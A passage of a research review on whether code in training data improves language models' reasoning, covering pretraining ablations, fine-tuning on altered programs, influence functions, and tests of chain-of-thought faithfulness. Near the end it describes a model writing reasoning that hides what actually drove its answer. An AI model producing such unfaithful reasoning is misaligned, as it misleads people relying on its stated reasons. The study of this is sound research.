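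Petty and colleagues tried both designs. If m is the share of code in the training data, then in the fixed-total design

N_code = m × N_total and N_text = (1 − m) × N_total

with N_total at 132 billion tokens and m between 0 and 90 percent. In the added-code design they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and let the total grow:

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

At 50 percent code, a model in the fixed-total design is trained on 66 billion tokens each of code and text, while one in the added-code design is trained on 132 billion of each. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals to compare extra code with the same amount of extra text. Testing the weakest version of the code hypothesis requires this comparison. Their models were small (374 million parameters), but they trained five for every mixture, each from a different random starting point.

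Arithmetic scores improved with code in the training data. The multiple-choice questions, such as what 68,824 times 42,716 is, came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores at different shares of code. In the fixed-total design, the line rose by about 6 points between no code and all code for one-digit problems and by about 12 for five-digit problems, but actual accuracy peaked at 40 to 50 percent code and then tended to fall. In the added-code design, the lines were steeper, with estimated gains of roughly 9 to 20 points at 50 percent code. Their arithmetic slopes exclude the text-only models trained on extra data, so longer training may explain part of the steeper rise.

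They also fine-tuned the models to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical notation, and tested them on sentences that put familiar structures in new positions. On the simpler of two notations, the fitted line rose by 14.7 points in the fixed-total design and 16.5 in the added-code design. With extra text instead of code, it fell by 4.8 points. This is the study's best evidence that code contributes something other text does not. The models had become better at working out who did what to whom, not simply at balancing brackets, since code made little difference to how often their brackets matched.

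Code made models worse at tasks that depend on ordinary language or facts. On a task that required turning active sentences into passive ones, the fitted line fell by 41.6 points in the fixed-total design and 26.3 in the added-code design, where models with extra English did better than models with extra code. On general knowledge it fell by 8.4 and 9.7 points. Code had practically no effect on a task about what a speaker's answer implies, with slopes of −1.3 and +0.6 points, though Petty and colleagues list it among the tasks that code harms in both designs.

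To find out whether code helps overall, they calculated a slope for every BIG-bench task that does not involve programming. They then shuffled the shares of code within each task to see what slopes chance would produce. On multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total design, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006). The mean, the lower quartile and the skew did not differ significantly. Code therefore changed which tasks the models were good at and clearly helped on some, but did not demonstrably raise their average. Petty and colleagues later write that code tends to improve aggregate performance by a statistically significant amount, which is more than these tests support.

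In all of these tests, the models had to give or choose an answer without writing out steps, so the study measures D_code − D_text. An increase in that difference alone makes the chain-of-thought gain smaller. Better arithmetic could also raise the score with written steps, because small errors add up over a chain, but models with 374 million parameters are probably too small to write chains long enough to show this.

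### How much code, and when

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments at the company Cohere, pretraining 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. For their text-only data, they took a standard corpus and removed everything from GitHub and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

In one experiment, six of the smaller models were trained for 200 billion tokens each, with shares of code from 0 to 100 percent. The model with 25 percent code had the highest average on natural-language reasoning, 3.4 percent above the model with none. Reasoning scores held up until 75 percent code and then dropped, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3 percent below the one trained only on text. World knowledge scores declined from the start, by 3.4 percent at 25 percent code, 31 percent at 75 percent and 86 percent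 at 100 percent.

These percentages are relative. If the text-only model averaged 50 percent, an improvement of 3.4 percent would bring it to 51.7 percent.

The order of the data mattered more than the amount of code. These are the improvements in reasoning over a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text:

| Training schedule | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Half code and half text throughout | 3.2 |
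| Half code and half text, then mostly text | 8.2 |
| Code only, then mostly text | 8.8 |

Aryabumi and colleagues give 8.2 percent as their main result because that schedule also did best on world knowledge. The text in the later phase included 10 percent code, so a model that trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of this mixture saw 55 percent code overall. The model that trained on half code throughout saw about the same share but improved less than half as much. One explanation is that a model learns something useful from code early on and then needs ordinary text to apply it to questions in ordinary language. But the text-only model had a single phase of training, so the two-phase schedule itself could account for some of the difference.

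Code also helped at the end of pretraining. Developers often finish with a short phase on their best data, called a cooldown. When Aryabumi and colleagues put 20 percent code into a cooldown of 40 billion tokens, reasoning scores rose by 3.6 percent. A cooldown of the same length without code did not raise them.

The study's score for what it calls natural-language reasoning is an average over 11 benchmarks, which cover tasks such as reading comprehension, inference from one sentence to another, and choosing plausible endings to stories. The paper describes no condition in which a model writes steps before answering. Written steps would probably have added little on many of these tasks, since Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain from them on questions about everyday life. The study gives good evidence that training on some code improves direct answers on such benchmarks, but like the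 study by Petty and colleagues, it does not measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

### Removing only the pure code

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that earlier studies lumped together pure code and documents that mix code with text. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven parts, giving each of these two kinds of data its own part. The pure code came mostly from GitHub and excluded even the programmers' comments. They then trained models on the whole corpus, on the corpus without pure code, and on the corpus without mathematics, scaling up the remaining parts to keep the number of training tokens the same. The mixed documents stayed in throughout.

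Zhao and colleagues' main result is that models trained with pure code scored 14.38 percent lower on average in mathematics than models trained without it. Scores with pure code were 0.4 percent higher on GSM8K, but on the harder benchmarks they were lower, by 22.64 percent on MATH, 47.16 percent on OlympiadBench and 71.53 percent on Minerva. The paper does not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but they must be relative, because no model in the detailed results scores above 20 percent on Minerva.

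Those detailed results cover four smaller models, two of which are ordinary transformers and two of which are mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

| Model | GSM8K, all data (%) | No pure code (%) | No mathematics (%) | MATH-500, all data (%) | No pure code (%) | No mathematics (%) |
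|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 7.0 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 8.8 |
| 5 billion parameters | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| 1 billion parameters | 27.0 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 3.0 |

Removing pure code changed the GSM8K score by no more than 3.3 points and raised it in three of the four models. Removing mathematics lowered it by 16 to 29 points. Mathematical text therefore mattered far more than pure code for solving word problems.

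The harm from pure code is less certain. All four models scored higher on MATH-500 without it, but all four scored higher on OlympiadBench with it, the opposite of the 47 percent fall in the main result. The model with 16 experts, for example, scored 14.2 percent on OlympiadBench with pure code and 10.8 percent without. Zhao and colleagues describe the smaller models as consistent with the main result, which is true of the overall mathematics average but not of OlympiadBench. They list one score per setting with no margin of error. They also list identical averages for the two mixture-of-experts models in four of the five benchmark groups, although the individual scores differ, which looks like a copying error.

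Because the total is fixed, removing pure code leaves room for more of everything else, including mathematics. If a corpus is 20 percent pure code and 10 percent mathematics, removing the code raises the share of mathematics to 10/80, or 12.5 percent, so the model sees a quarter more of it. A higher score on MATH may come from that extra mathematics rather than from the absence of code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the effect of substituting one kind of data for another. An added-code design like that of Petty and colleagues would show whether pure code is harmful or merely less useful than the data that replaced it.

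The 10 trillion tokens are also the size of the corpus, and the models probably saw only a small part of it. Zhao and colleagues describe a run of 24,000 updates on 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. Each sequence would have to be about 200,000 tokens long to cover the whole corpus.

### What this means for the chain-of-thought gain

Zhao and colleagues do not say how they prompted the models for GSM8K or report direct answering as a separate condition. However, the model with 5 billion parameters that scored 64.6 percent almost certainly wrote out its steps, since Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, scored only 23.1 percent when it answered directly.

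If so, their results supply S_code − S_text, the term missing from the other studies, and on GSM8K it is close to zero. The rearranged formula then becomes

G_code − G_text ≈ −(D_code − D_text)

Pure code could have raised the chain-of-thought gain on GSM8K only by lowering the accuracy of direct answers, which no proponent of the code hypothesis has in mind. This is stronger evidence against a special role for code than any comparison of released models provides. A model trained without pure code solved 63.1 percent of the problems, so pure code is not necessary for a large gain, unless that model could solve most of them directly.

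The result does not show whether mixed code and text is necessary, because every model was trained on it. The models were also trained on plenty of mathematical text. In a corpus with little mathematics, programs might be one of the few sources of precise calculations, and removing them might matter more. Petty and colleagues trained on general web pages and found an improvement in arithmetic, which fits this idea, but neither study tested it.

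### Mathematical text organized like code

Zhao and colleagues looked for other data that might improve reasoning. They trained a simple text classifier to distinguish code from ordinary prose, using 200,000 samples of each, and then ran it on their mathematical text. The documents it labelled as code contained mathematics organized into explicit subgoals, separate cases and checks. The researchers call these documents "cognitive scaffolds".

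In one example, the task is to find all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution, written in numbered steps with headings, sets d = n² + n + 1 and shows that n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by d. It uses this to reduce the condition to d dividing 2n + 1, then limits the possible values of n. The solution states each intermediate result, like a written chain of thought and unlike most programs.

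When these documents replaced part of the other mathematical text, the average mathematics score rose by 17.56 percent. The score rose by 23.17 percent on MATH and 47.78 percent on OlympiadBench, while performance on programming fell by only about 1 percent. Because the total amount of mathematics stayed the same, this comparison avoids the problem with removing pure code.

It does not isolate the layout as the cause, however. The selected documents were more than five times as long as the problems in the MATH collection and averaged 4.4 derivation steps instead of 3.4. Longer and more detailed solutions might help regardless of layout. Separating the two effects would require comparing the selected documents with equally long and detailed solutions in plain paragraphs.

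The selected documents lowered performance on easier problems, with GSM8K scores falling by 6.29 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning interferes when a model could solve a problem directly in ordinary language. Alternatively, the replaced text may have contained more easy word problems. In either case, data that improve reasoning on one benchmark can weaken it on another, so a single average cannot test whether code improves reasoning in general.

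Zhao and colleagues conclude that mixtures of text with code or mathematics explain the gains others have credited to code. Their experiments make this plausible but don't test it directly. They never removed the mixed code and text, and their successful replacement involved only mathematical documents.

### From small models to larger ones

Pretraining is expensive, so most of these models are tiny by current standards, and their results may not hold for larger ones. For *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and curated sources such as Wikipedia. Web pages made up 25, 45 or 65 percent of a mixture. Every mixture included code from one of two collections, so the study has no model trained without code. The researchers wanted to know whether the mixtures that do best after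 pretraining still do best after fine-tuning on instructions.

A mixture's accuracy before fine-tuning often did not predict its accuracy afterwards. The correlation between the two averaged about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it was −0.31 for the smaller models. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a single negative value means little. But ranking data mixtures by how their base models perform is an unreliable guide to the fine-tuned models people use.

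Some effects also reversed with model size. Restricting web pages to educational ones raised accuracy on inference between sentences by 5.0 points in the smaller models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. On commonsense benchmarks, a mixture that improved one test often worsened another, so an average can depend on which tests a researcher includes. Fan and colleagues did not study written steps or the effect of leaving code out, but their results give reason to be cautious about a 3 percent improvement in a model with 470 million parameters. Aryabumi and colleagues checked their schedules at 2.8 billion parameters and found the same pattern, though the comparisons they describe at that size include only models trained on code.

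### What counted as code

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | What the researchers held fixed | What counted as code | Did the model write steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | 42 billion with code, 26.5 billion without | Number of parameters | Python files | No, the input supplied them |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 132 to 264 billion | Total data, or amount of text | GitHub files, with comments | No |
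| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 200 to 400 billion, before any cooldown | Total data | Programs and markup, sometimes notebooks and question-and-answer pages | None described |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 and 5 billion, plus mixture-of-experts models | Not stated | Total data | Programs without comments | Probably, on GSM8K |
| Fan and colleagues | 240 million and 1 billion | 12 and 52 billion | Total data at each size | Two public code collections | No |

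Differing definitions of code may explain why Aryabumi and colleagues found a benefit and Zhao and colleagues mostly did not. Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code. A Markdown file on GitHub is usually documentation, and much of an HTML page is ordinary prose, so adding "code" also added explanations. Their text-only models had no StackExchange pages either. Zhao and colleagues put such documents in a separate category and kept them in every model. Aryabumi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding both programs and technical writing to ordinary text, while Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding programs to a corpus that already included technical writing.

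Another experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They compared a model trained only on code from the web with models trained after some of that code was replaced. Replacing 20 percent of the code with markup improved natural-language reasoning by 2.8 percent, and replacing 15 percent with GitHub discussions, StackExchange pages and notebooks improved it by 6.3 percent. But these models had no other text to learn from, so almost anything containing English might have helped.

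The largest improvement, 9 percent, came when 10 percent of the data was synthetic Python problems whose correctness the developers had formally verified. This suggests that the quality of code matters as well as the amount of explanation around it. The problems are proprietary, so outside researchers can't check how much explanation they contain.

Comments also make code harder to separate from ordinary language, because programmers often use them to describe what the next few lines do. Only Zhao and colleagues report removing these descriptions. Petty and colleagues kept them and speculate that pairing a block of code with a description of its purpose may be important for tasks other than programming.

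The definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different tests and replaced code with different text. On PIQA and HellaSwag, which cover everyday physics and plausible continuations, Zhao and colleagues found scores about 2 percent lower with pure code, whereas Aryabumi and colleagues found a small improvement on a broader average of similar tasks. Effects this small could come from the quality of the text that replaced the code.

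No model in these studies was shown to be free of code. Petty and colleagues used C4, as UL2's developers had, and expect that some code got through its filter. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept mixed code and text. The model that Aryabumi and colleagues trained with no added code may come closest, since it scored zero on their programming tests. However, much of its data came from web pages and scientific papers, which can contain fragments of code. It would be a useful test of whether code is necessary if it were large enough to write sound chains of thought.

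An experiment with four models would separate the effects of programs and explanations. Researchers would train all four on the same ordinary text, then add pure code to the first, mixed code and text to the second, both to the third, and more ordinary text to the fourth. They would test each model on the same multistep problems, with and without written steps, and compare the gains from writing the steps. The models could be smaller than PaLM, because the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 already shows a chain-of-thought gain on GSM8K.

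## Which features of code matter, and which documents models draw on

Pretraining experiments can show whether adding code changes a model's scores, but they rarely show which feature of the code is responsible. It could be the layout, the names and comments, the branching logic, or the method used to solve the problem. Some researchers have tried to separate these by fine-tuning models on altered programs. Others have estimated which training documents made a model's answers more likely.

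### One program, thirteen alterations

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer 120,000 programming instructions with programs in ten languages. They also took 120,000 instructions and answers without code. They altered the programs in 13 ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each version. Their 3,331 experiments cover 14 models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

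One of the programs removes the vowels from a word and puts a full stop before each remaining letter, so that "Tour" becomes ".t.r". These are some of its altered versions:

| Alteration | Original excerpt | Altered excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | `for char in input_string:` | `for var_4 in var_1:` |
| Replace keywords with nonsense | `if char not in vowels:` | `garply i not in baz` |
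| Take a comment from another program | `# Process and print the result` | `// Queue for processing nodes` |
| Write absurd comments | `# Read input` | `# WARNING: Code may summon aliens` |
| Translate into an invented language | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` |
| Rewrite as pseudocode | `if char not in vowels` | `IF not vowel THEN append '.'+lowercase` |
| Rewrite as English steps | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | Append '.' before consonants and convert to lowercase |

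Before looking at the alterations, Waheed and colleagues checked whether unaltered code helped. They compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on code, on ordinary language, and on equal amounts of both. The code or mixed version did best on 64 percent of natural-language tasks, 86 percent of tasks in mathematics and code understanding, and every code-generation task. Because these are two of the four versions, one of them would do best half the time by chance, so the 64 percent is only modest evidence that code helps outside mathematics and programming.

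Almost every alteration lowered scores compared with the original programs. Waheed and colleagues divide the alterations into structural ones, which change layout or notation, and semantic ones, which change names, keywords or comments. The structural ones lowered scores more, especially in mathematics and programming, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

The structural group is very mixed, however. Although pseudocode and flowcharts belong to it, they often matched or beat the original programs on everything except writing code, using far fewer tokens. Numbered steps in English generally did worst. So a model seems to benefit from a compact notation that makes branches and loops easy to see, but the notation does not need the exact syntax of a programming language.

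The poor results for English steps are some evidence against the usual intuition behind the code hypothesis. Fu, Peng and Khot thought code might help because a program solves a task step by step. If the sequence of steps were the useful part, a numbered list of the same steps should have worked about as well. But the lists are not much like a chain of thought. They explain how to write the program, with steps such as defining a function, instead of working through a particular case, and like most programs, they leave out the intermediate results.

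### Whether a program's meaning matters

Some of the alterations made the programs very hard for a person to read, by replacing keywords with nonsense words or adding comments that contradicted the code. Models trained on these versions often did nearly as well as models trained on the originals. They also often matched or beat models trained on milder alterations, such as code without its comments. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the models exploit regular surface patterns that remain after the alterations.

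This is good evidence that sensible names and accurate comments matter little in fine-tuning, but weak evidence that the meaning of a program doesn't matter, because none of the 13 alterations changed the intended solution. A program with absurd comments still runs as before. Even with nonsense keywords, a model that knows Python could work out much of the program from the positions of the words. Each program also followed an English instruction describing its task, so removing the comments did not remove all the explanation.

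A stronger test would use programs that run but compute the wrong thing, for instance by adding where they should subtract. Researchers could also pair each instruction with a working program for a different problem. If models still improved as much, the meaning of the programs would be unlikely to explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on prompts by making the reasoning in worked examples invalid.

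The choice of programming language made only a small difference. With about 12,000 training examples in each language, models trained on Python often did best on natural-language tasks, while those trained on Java and Rust often ranked near the top in mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the extra structural detail in lower-level languages helps with mathematics.

### How complicated the code is

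In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether complicated programs teach more than simple ones. They measured complexity by the number of logical lines of code and by cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. For a simple function, cyclomatic complexity is one more than the number of decision points, so the vowel-removing function, with one loop and one condition, has a cyclomatic complexity of 3.

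A difficult problem usually needs a complicated program, so Twist and colleagues built two datasets to separate problem difficulty from code complexity. The first contains simpler and more complicated solutions to the same problems, and the second contains different problems with one solution each. They divided each dataset into five levels of complexity and made a control set that mixed all five. Every training set had 8,087 examples. They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks.

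Training on code often improved scores more than training on the same number of ordinary conversations, but some training sets made no difference or lowered scores. Accuracy typically peaked at a middle level of complexity. In 83 percent of experiments, training on code of one complexity level worked better than a control that mixed levels.

Chance alone could explain the 83 percent figure, which appears to count every experiment in which at least one of the five complexity levels beat the control. If all six training sets were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the control would come first one time in six, and at least one level would beat it the other five times, or 83 percent of the time. The peak at middle levels is a little more informative, but three of the five levels are in the middle, so a random peak would fall there 60 percent of the time. Twist and colleagues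 recommend matching the level of complexity to the model, which suggests that the best level varied, as it would by chance.

### What the programs compute

In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 35,974 Python solutions into ten categories by the main kind of computation they perform, such as sorting, counting with hash tables, or dynamic programming. One AI system assigned the labels and another reviewed some of them. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned six instruction-trained models on 1,706 examples from each category, and on a balanced mixture of the same size. They tested the fine-tuned models on eleven tasks and averaged the scores over three runs.

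The balanced mixture raised the average score on five question-answering tests in all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. On mathematics, the average score rose in four models, though by only 0.1 points in one of them, and fell by 3.0 points in Gemma 2.

The effect of a single category could reverse from one model or test to another. These are the changes in points on problems from MATH:

| Training programs | Llama 3.1, medium problems | Llama 3.1, hard problems | Llama 3.2, medium problems |
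|---|---|---|---|
| General implementation and utilities | +7.6 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Dynamic programming | −2.9 | +1.5 | +1.9 |

If models learned a general way of breaking problems down from dynamic programming, its effect on similar mathematics problems should not change sign so easily. Yu and colleagues did no significance tests, so some of these reversals may be noise.

They also found that training on a mixture of two or three categories could beat training on either the whole collection or the best single category in the mixture. In 27 of 198 comparisons, the mixture beat both, and every category in it also helped when used alone. They present the finding as exploratory because they picked out these cases after seeing the results and the amount of training differed.

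The improvement in question answering is the most consistent result, but it is weak evidence about chains of thought. Two of the five tests, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA, improved in every model. The researchers scored both by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, so the model wrote no steps. All 60 models trained on a single category improved on the five-test average, but in a check using one run, only 45 still improved when the researchers left out those two tests. Fine-tuning on code therefore raised direct scores, which by itself would shrink the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Yu and colleagues also did not fine-tune a version on ordinary text, so the improvement may not be specific to code.

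### Models that had already read code

All the models in these three studies were pretrained on code. Fine-tuning could make them use an ability more often, or refine it, but the studies can't show where the ability came from. The fine-tuning data was also tiny compared with the pretraining data. Yu and colleagues capped each example at 4,096 tokens, so their 1,706 examples contain at most 7 million tokens, whereas even the small models in Aryabumi and colleagues' study were pretrained on 200 billion.

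A feature that makes no difference in fine-tuning might still matter in pretraining. A model that already understands Python can follow a program whose variables have names like `var_4`, but one learning from scratch might need meaningful names to connect programs with ordinary language. We can't infer what pretraining taught from what later training brings out, as was also the case with Qwen's habit of solving mathematics problems in Python.

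Research on procedural data addresses more directly where the ability to reason comes from. These data are sequences generated by simple algorithms, with no explanations or facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short initial phase on procedural data improved later pretraining on language, code or mathematics. These results suggest that a model can learn some useful structure without training on programs or prose. This fits the locality account, in which the relationships within the data matter more than whether the data are code. But better algorithmic skills may not lead to a larger chain-of-thought gain on word problems.

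### Estimating a document's influence

Researchers can use influence functions to estimate, without altering the data or retraining the model, how an answer would have changed if one document had counted for more in training. Retraining the model with that document weighted differently would measure the change directly, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation.

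Let θ* be the weights that minimize the average training loss J, and let L(x, θ) be the loss on document x. Giving the document a small extra weight ε means minimizing J(θ) + εL(x, θ) instead. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(x, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(x, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. If f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer, the chain rule then gives the document's influence on it:

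I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

A positive influence means that more weight on the document would make the answer more likely.

In an invented model with a single parameter, where H = 4, ∇L = −2 and ∇f = 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2), or 1.5. Giving the document 0.01 more weight in training would therefore raise the log-probability by about 0.015. If the rest of the training data constrained the parameter more strongly, with H = 40, the influence would be only 0.15.

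For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. A common approximation is EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and approximates the curvature within each layer by a Kronecker product A ⊗ S. A describes the layer's inputs, and S describes the gradients at its outputs. Because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, a computer only has to invert the two smaller matrices. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its exact block of H would have 256 trillion entries, while A and S together have 32 million. The "E" stands for a correction to the eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in each direction.

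### The documents behind simple calculations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens) and chose 80 questions for each model.

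Half the questions asked for facts and half required a calculation. The calculations were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both. The models wrote their steps first, and Ruis and colleagues measured each document's influence on the whole response. The log-probability of a response is

log P(c | q) + log P(a | q, c)

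so a document can score highly by making the model more likely to write that chain of thought, or by making the answer more likely once the chain is written.

For each pair of questions, they compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents. Documents tended to have a similar influence on questions that required the same kind of calculation with different numbers. This pattern was clear in three of the four combinations of model and task, and strongest when the larger model calculated slopes. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like calculations but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

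One document with worked solutions to order-of-operations exercises was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A list of trivia questions that included the height of Mount Everest was in the top ten for only 4 of 40 factual questions.

Ruis and colleagues also looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For the calculations, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A lack of such documents in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions lower in the rankings. They found only three such results for slopes and linear equations, so the argument is weaker there.

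The models therefore seem to have learned procedures from many worked cases instead of memorizing each result. This agrees with the small-model experiments, in which models combined relationships they had learned separately. But the calculations were very simple, and both models could already do them reliably. Each document in the sample also usually influenced the calculations less than the factual answers. Ruis and colleagues concede that the documents that matter most for reasoning might be too rare to appear in the sample. They think this unlikely, since the top documents were clearly relevant and the models would probably not need rare documents to multiply small numbers.

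### Code among the most helpful and most harmful documents

The slope questions show most clearly what the useful documents contain. Documents showing how to calculate a slope appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A model can learn the procedure from either code or a formula. Of the 20 different documents of this kind that Ruis and colleagues found, seven did the calculation in code, including a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and 13 gave it as a mathematical formula.

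They then counted how many of the influential documents came from each source. StackExchange supplied ten times as many of the top-ranked documents as its share of the pretraining data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many as their share would predict. StackExchange mixes code with explanation, which fits the suggestion that mixed code and text is more useful than pure code. However, the network also has mathematics sites, so part of its influence may come from worked problems that contain no code.

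A source can be over-represented among the top documents and still supply only a minority of them. For example, if code made up 10 percent of the pretraining data and its share of the top documents were twice that, it would supply only 20 percent of them.

Code was also over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the models' responses less likely. A program that solves a problem differently, or a page that presents the solution in another format, might have this effect. The influence scores suggest that code affects mathematical responses more than most text does, but they don't show that the overall effect is positive. Ruis and colleagues don't settle which kinds of code help or harm.

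In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, which they trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples. Most of the examples that helped with mathematics were mathematical, though programming examples also made a noticeable contribution. Mathematics examples also helped with programming, but training on the same kind of problem helped more.

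### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions are useful only if the documents they rank highly actually affect the model. Ruis and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, then retraining it without the 300 most influential examples. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 23.05, compared with 22.15 when they removed 300 random examples. In similar tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential examples lowered accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension more than removing random ones. But all these tests removed fine-tuning data, while the paper's main results concern pretraining.

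Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2 models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test sentences that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the removed sentences made up as much as 86 percent of the top ten for expressions such as "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". The share for reflexives was considerably higher in models trained on less text. For facts, the removed sentences made up at most 35 percent. A keyword search picked out the reflexives perfectly.

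Many of the other top sentences were relevant. The sentence "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In one test on facts, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A highly ranked document is therefore often related to the answer, but may not contain the feature the researcher is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not isolate the property of interest in this way. A procedure such as calculating a slope is harder to isolate than a single word, so judging relevance by reading the top documents can lead to errors.

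### Influential documents can be replaceable

Even an accurate influence score does not show that a model needs a document. If a corpus contains two equally clear explanations of how to calculate a slope, removing one might change very little because the model can learn from the other, but removing both could have a large effect. Influence functions estimate the effect of changing one document at a time, which Sindlinger and colleagues note can miss the combined effect of a group.

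They retrained the model on Wikipedia after removing the sentences that supported a set of facts. The new model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the original had learned, but it still got about 60 percent of them right. It also learned some that the original had not. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter, and the model could also have guessed facts or inferred them from related text.

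The scores also depend on the stage of training at which researchers calculate them. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code and measured how a single training step on each sample changed its performance on programming tasks. The helpful kinds of sample changed during training, stabilized only in the later stages, and differed between programming tasks. Ruis and colleagues used only the final weights of the base models, so their rankings can't show whether code was more useful early in pretraining, as some experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues suggest.

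For these reasons, the high influence of code doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing pure code barely changed GSM8K scores. A program that calculates a slope may strongly affect how a model answers a question about slopes, but without that program, the model might learn the same thing from a textbook that gives the formula.

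## Tests of whether the written steps reflect the computation

Ruis and colleagues calculated influence scores for a model's whole response. The scores therefore don't show whether the model worked out its answer by writing the chain of thought or settled on an answer first and then wrote steps that lead to it.

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and a model writes an argument for B and then answers B. We can ask whether each step of the argument follows from the ones before it, whether the model would have chosen B without writing anything, and whether the argument includes what caused the model to choose B. If the model would have answered C without the note, an argument that leaves out the note omits the deciding factor, even if every step follows.

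A reader can judge validity from the text alone, as Wei and colleagues did when they found 48 of 50 chains sound. The other two questions concern faithfulness, and answering them requires an experiment. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that nobody has a separate record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the chain. Each experiment can therefore only rule out one way a chain might be unfaithful.

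### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Lanham and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the written steps, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model trained by Anthropic. They sampled 100 chains of thought for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

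One question says 30 percent of Huhulians own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 percent. When the 24 in its chain of thought was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent. Its answer therefore depended on the altered step.

The last two columns show how often such changes altered the answer, averaged over the different places in the chain:

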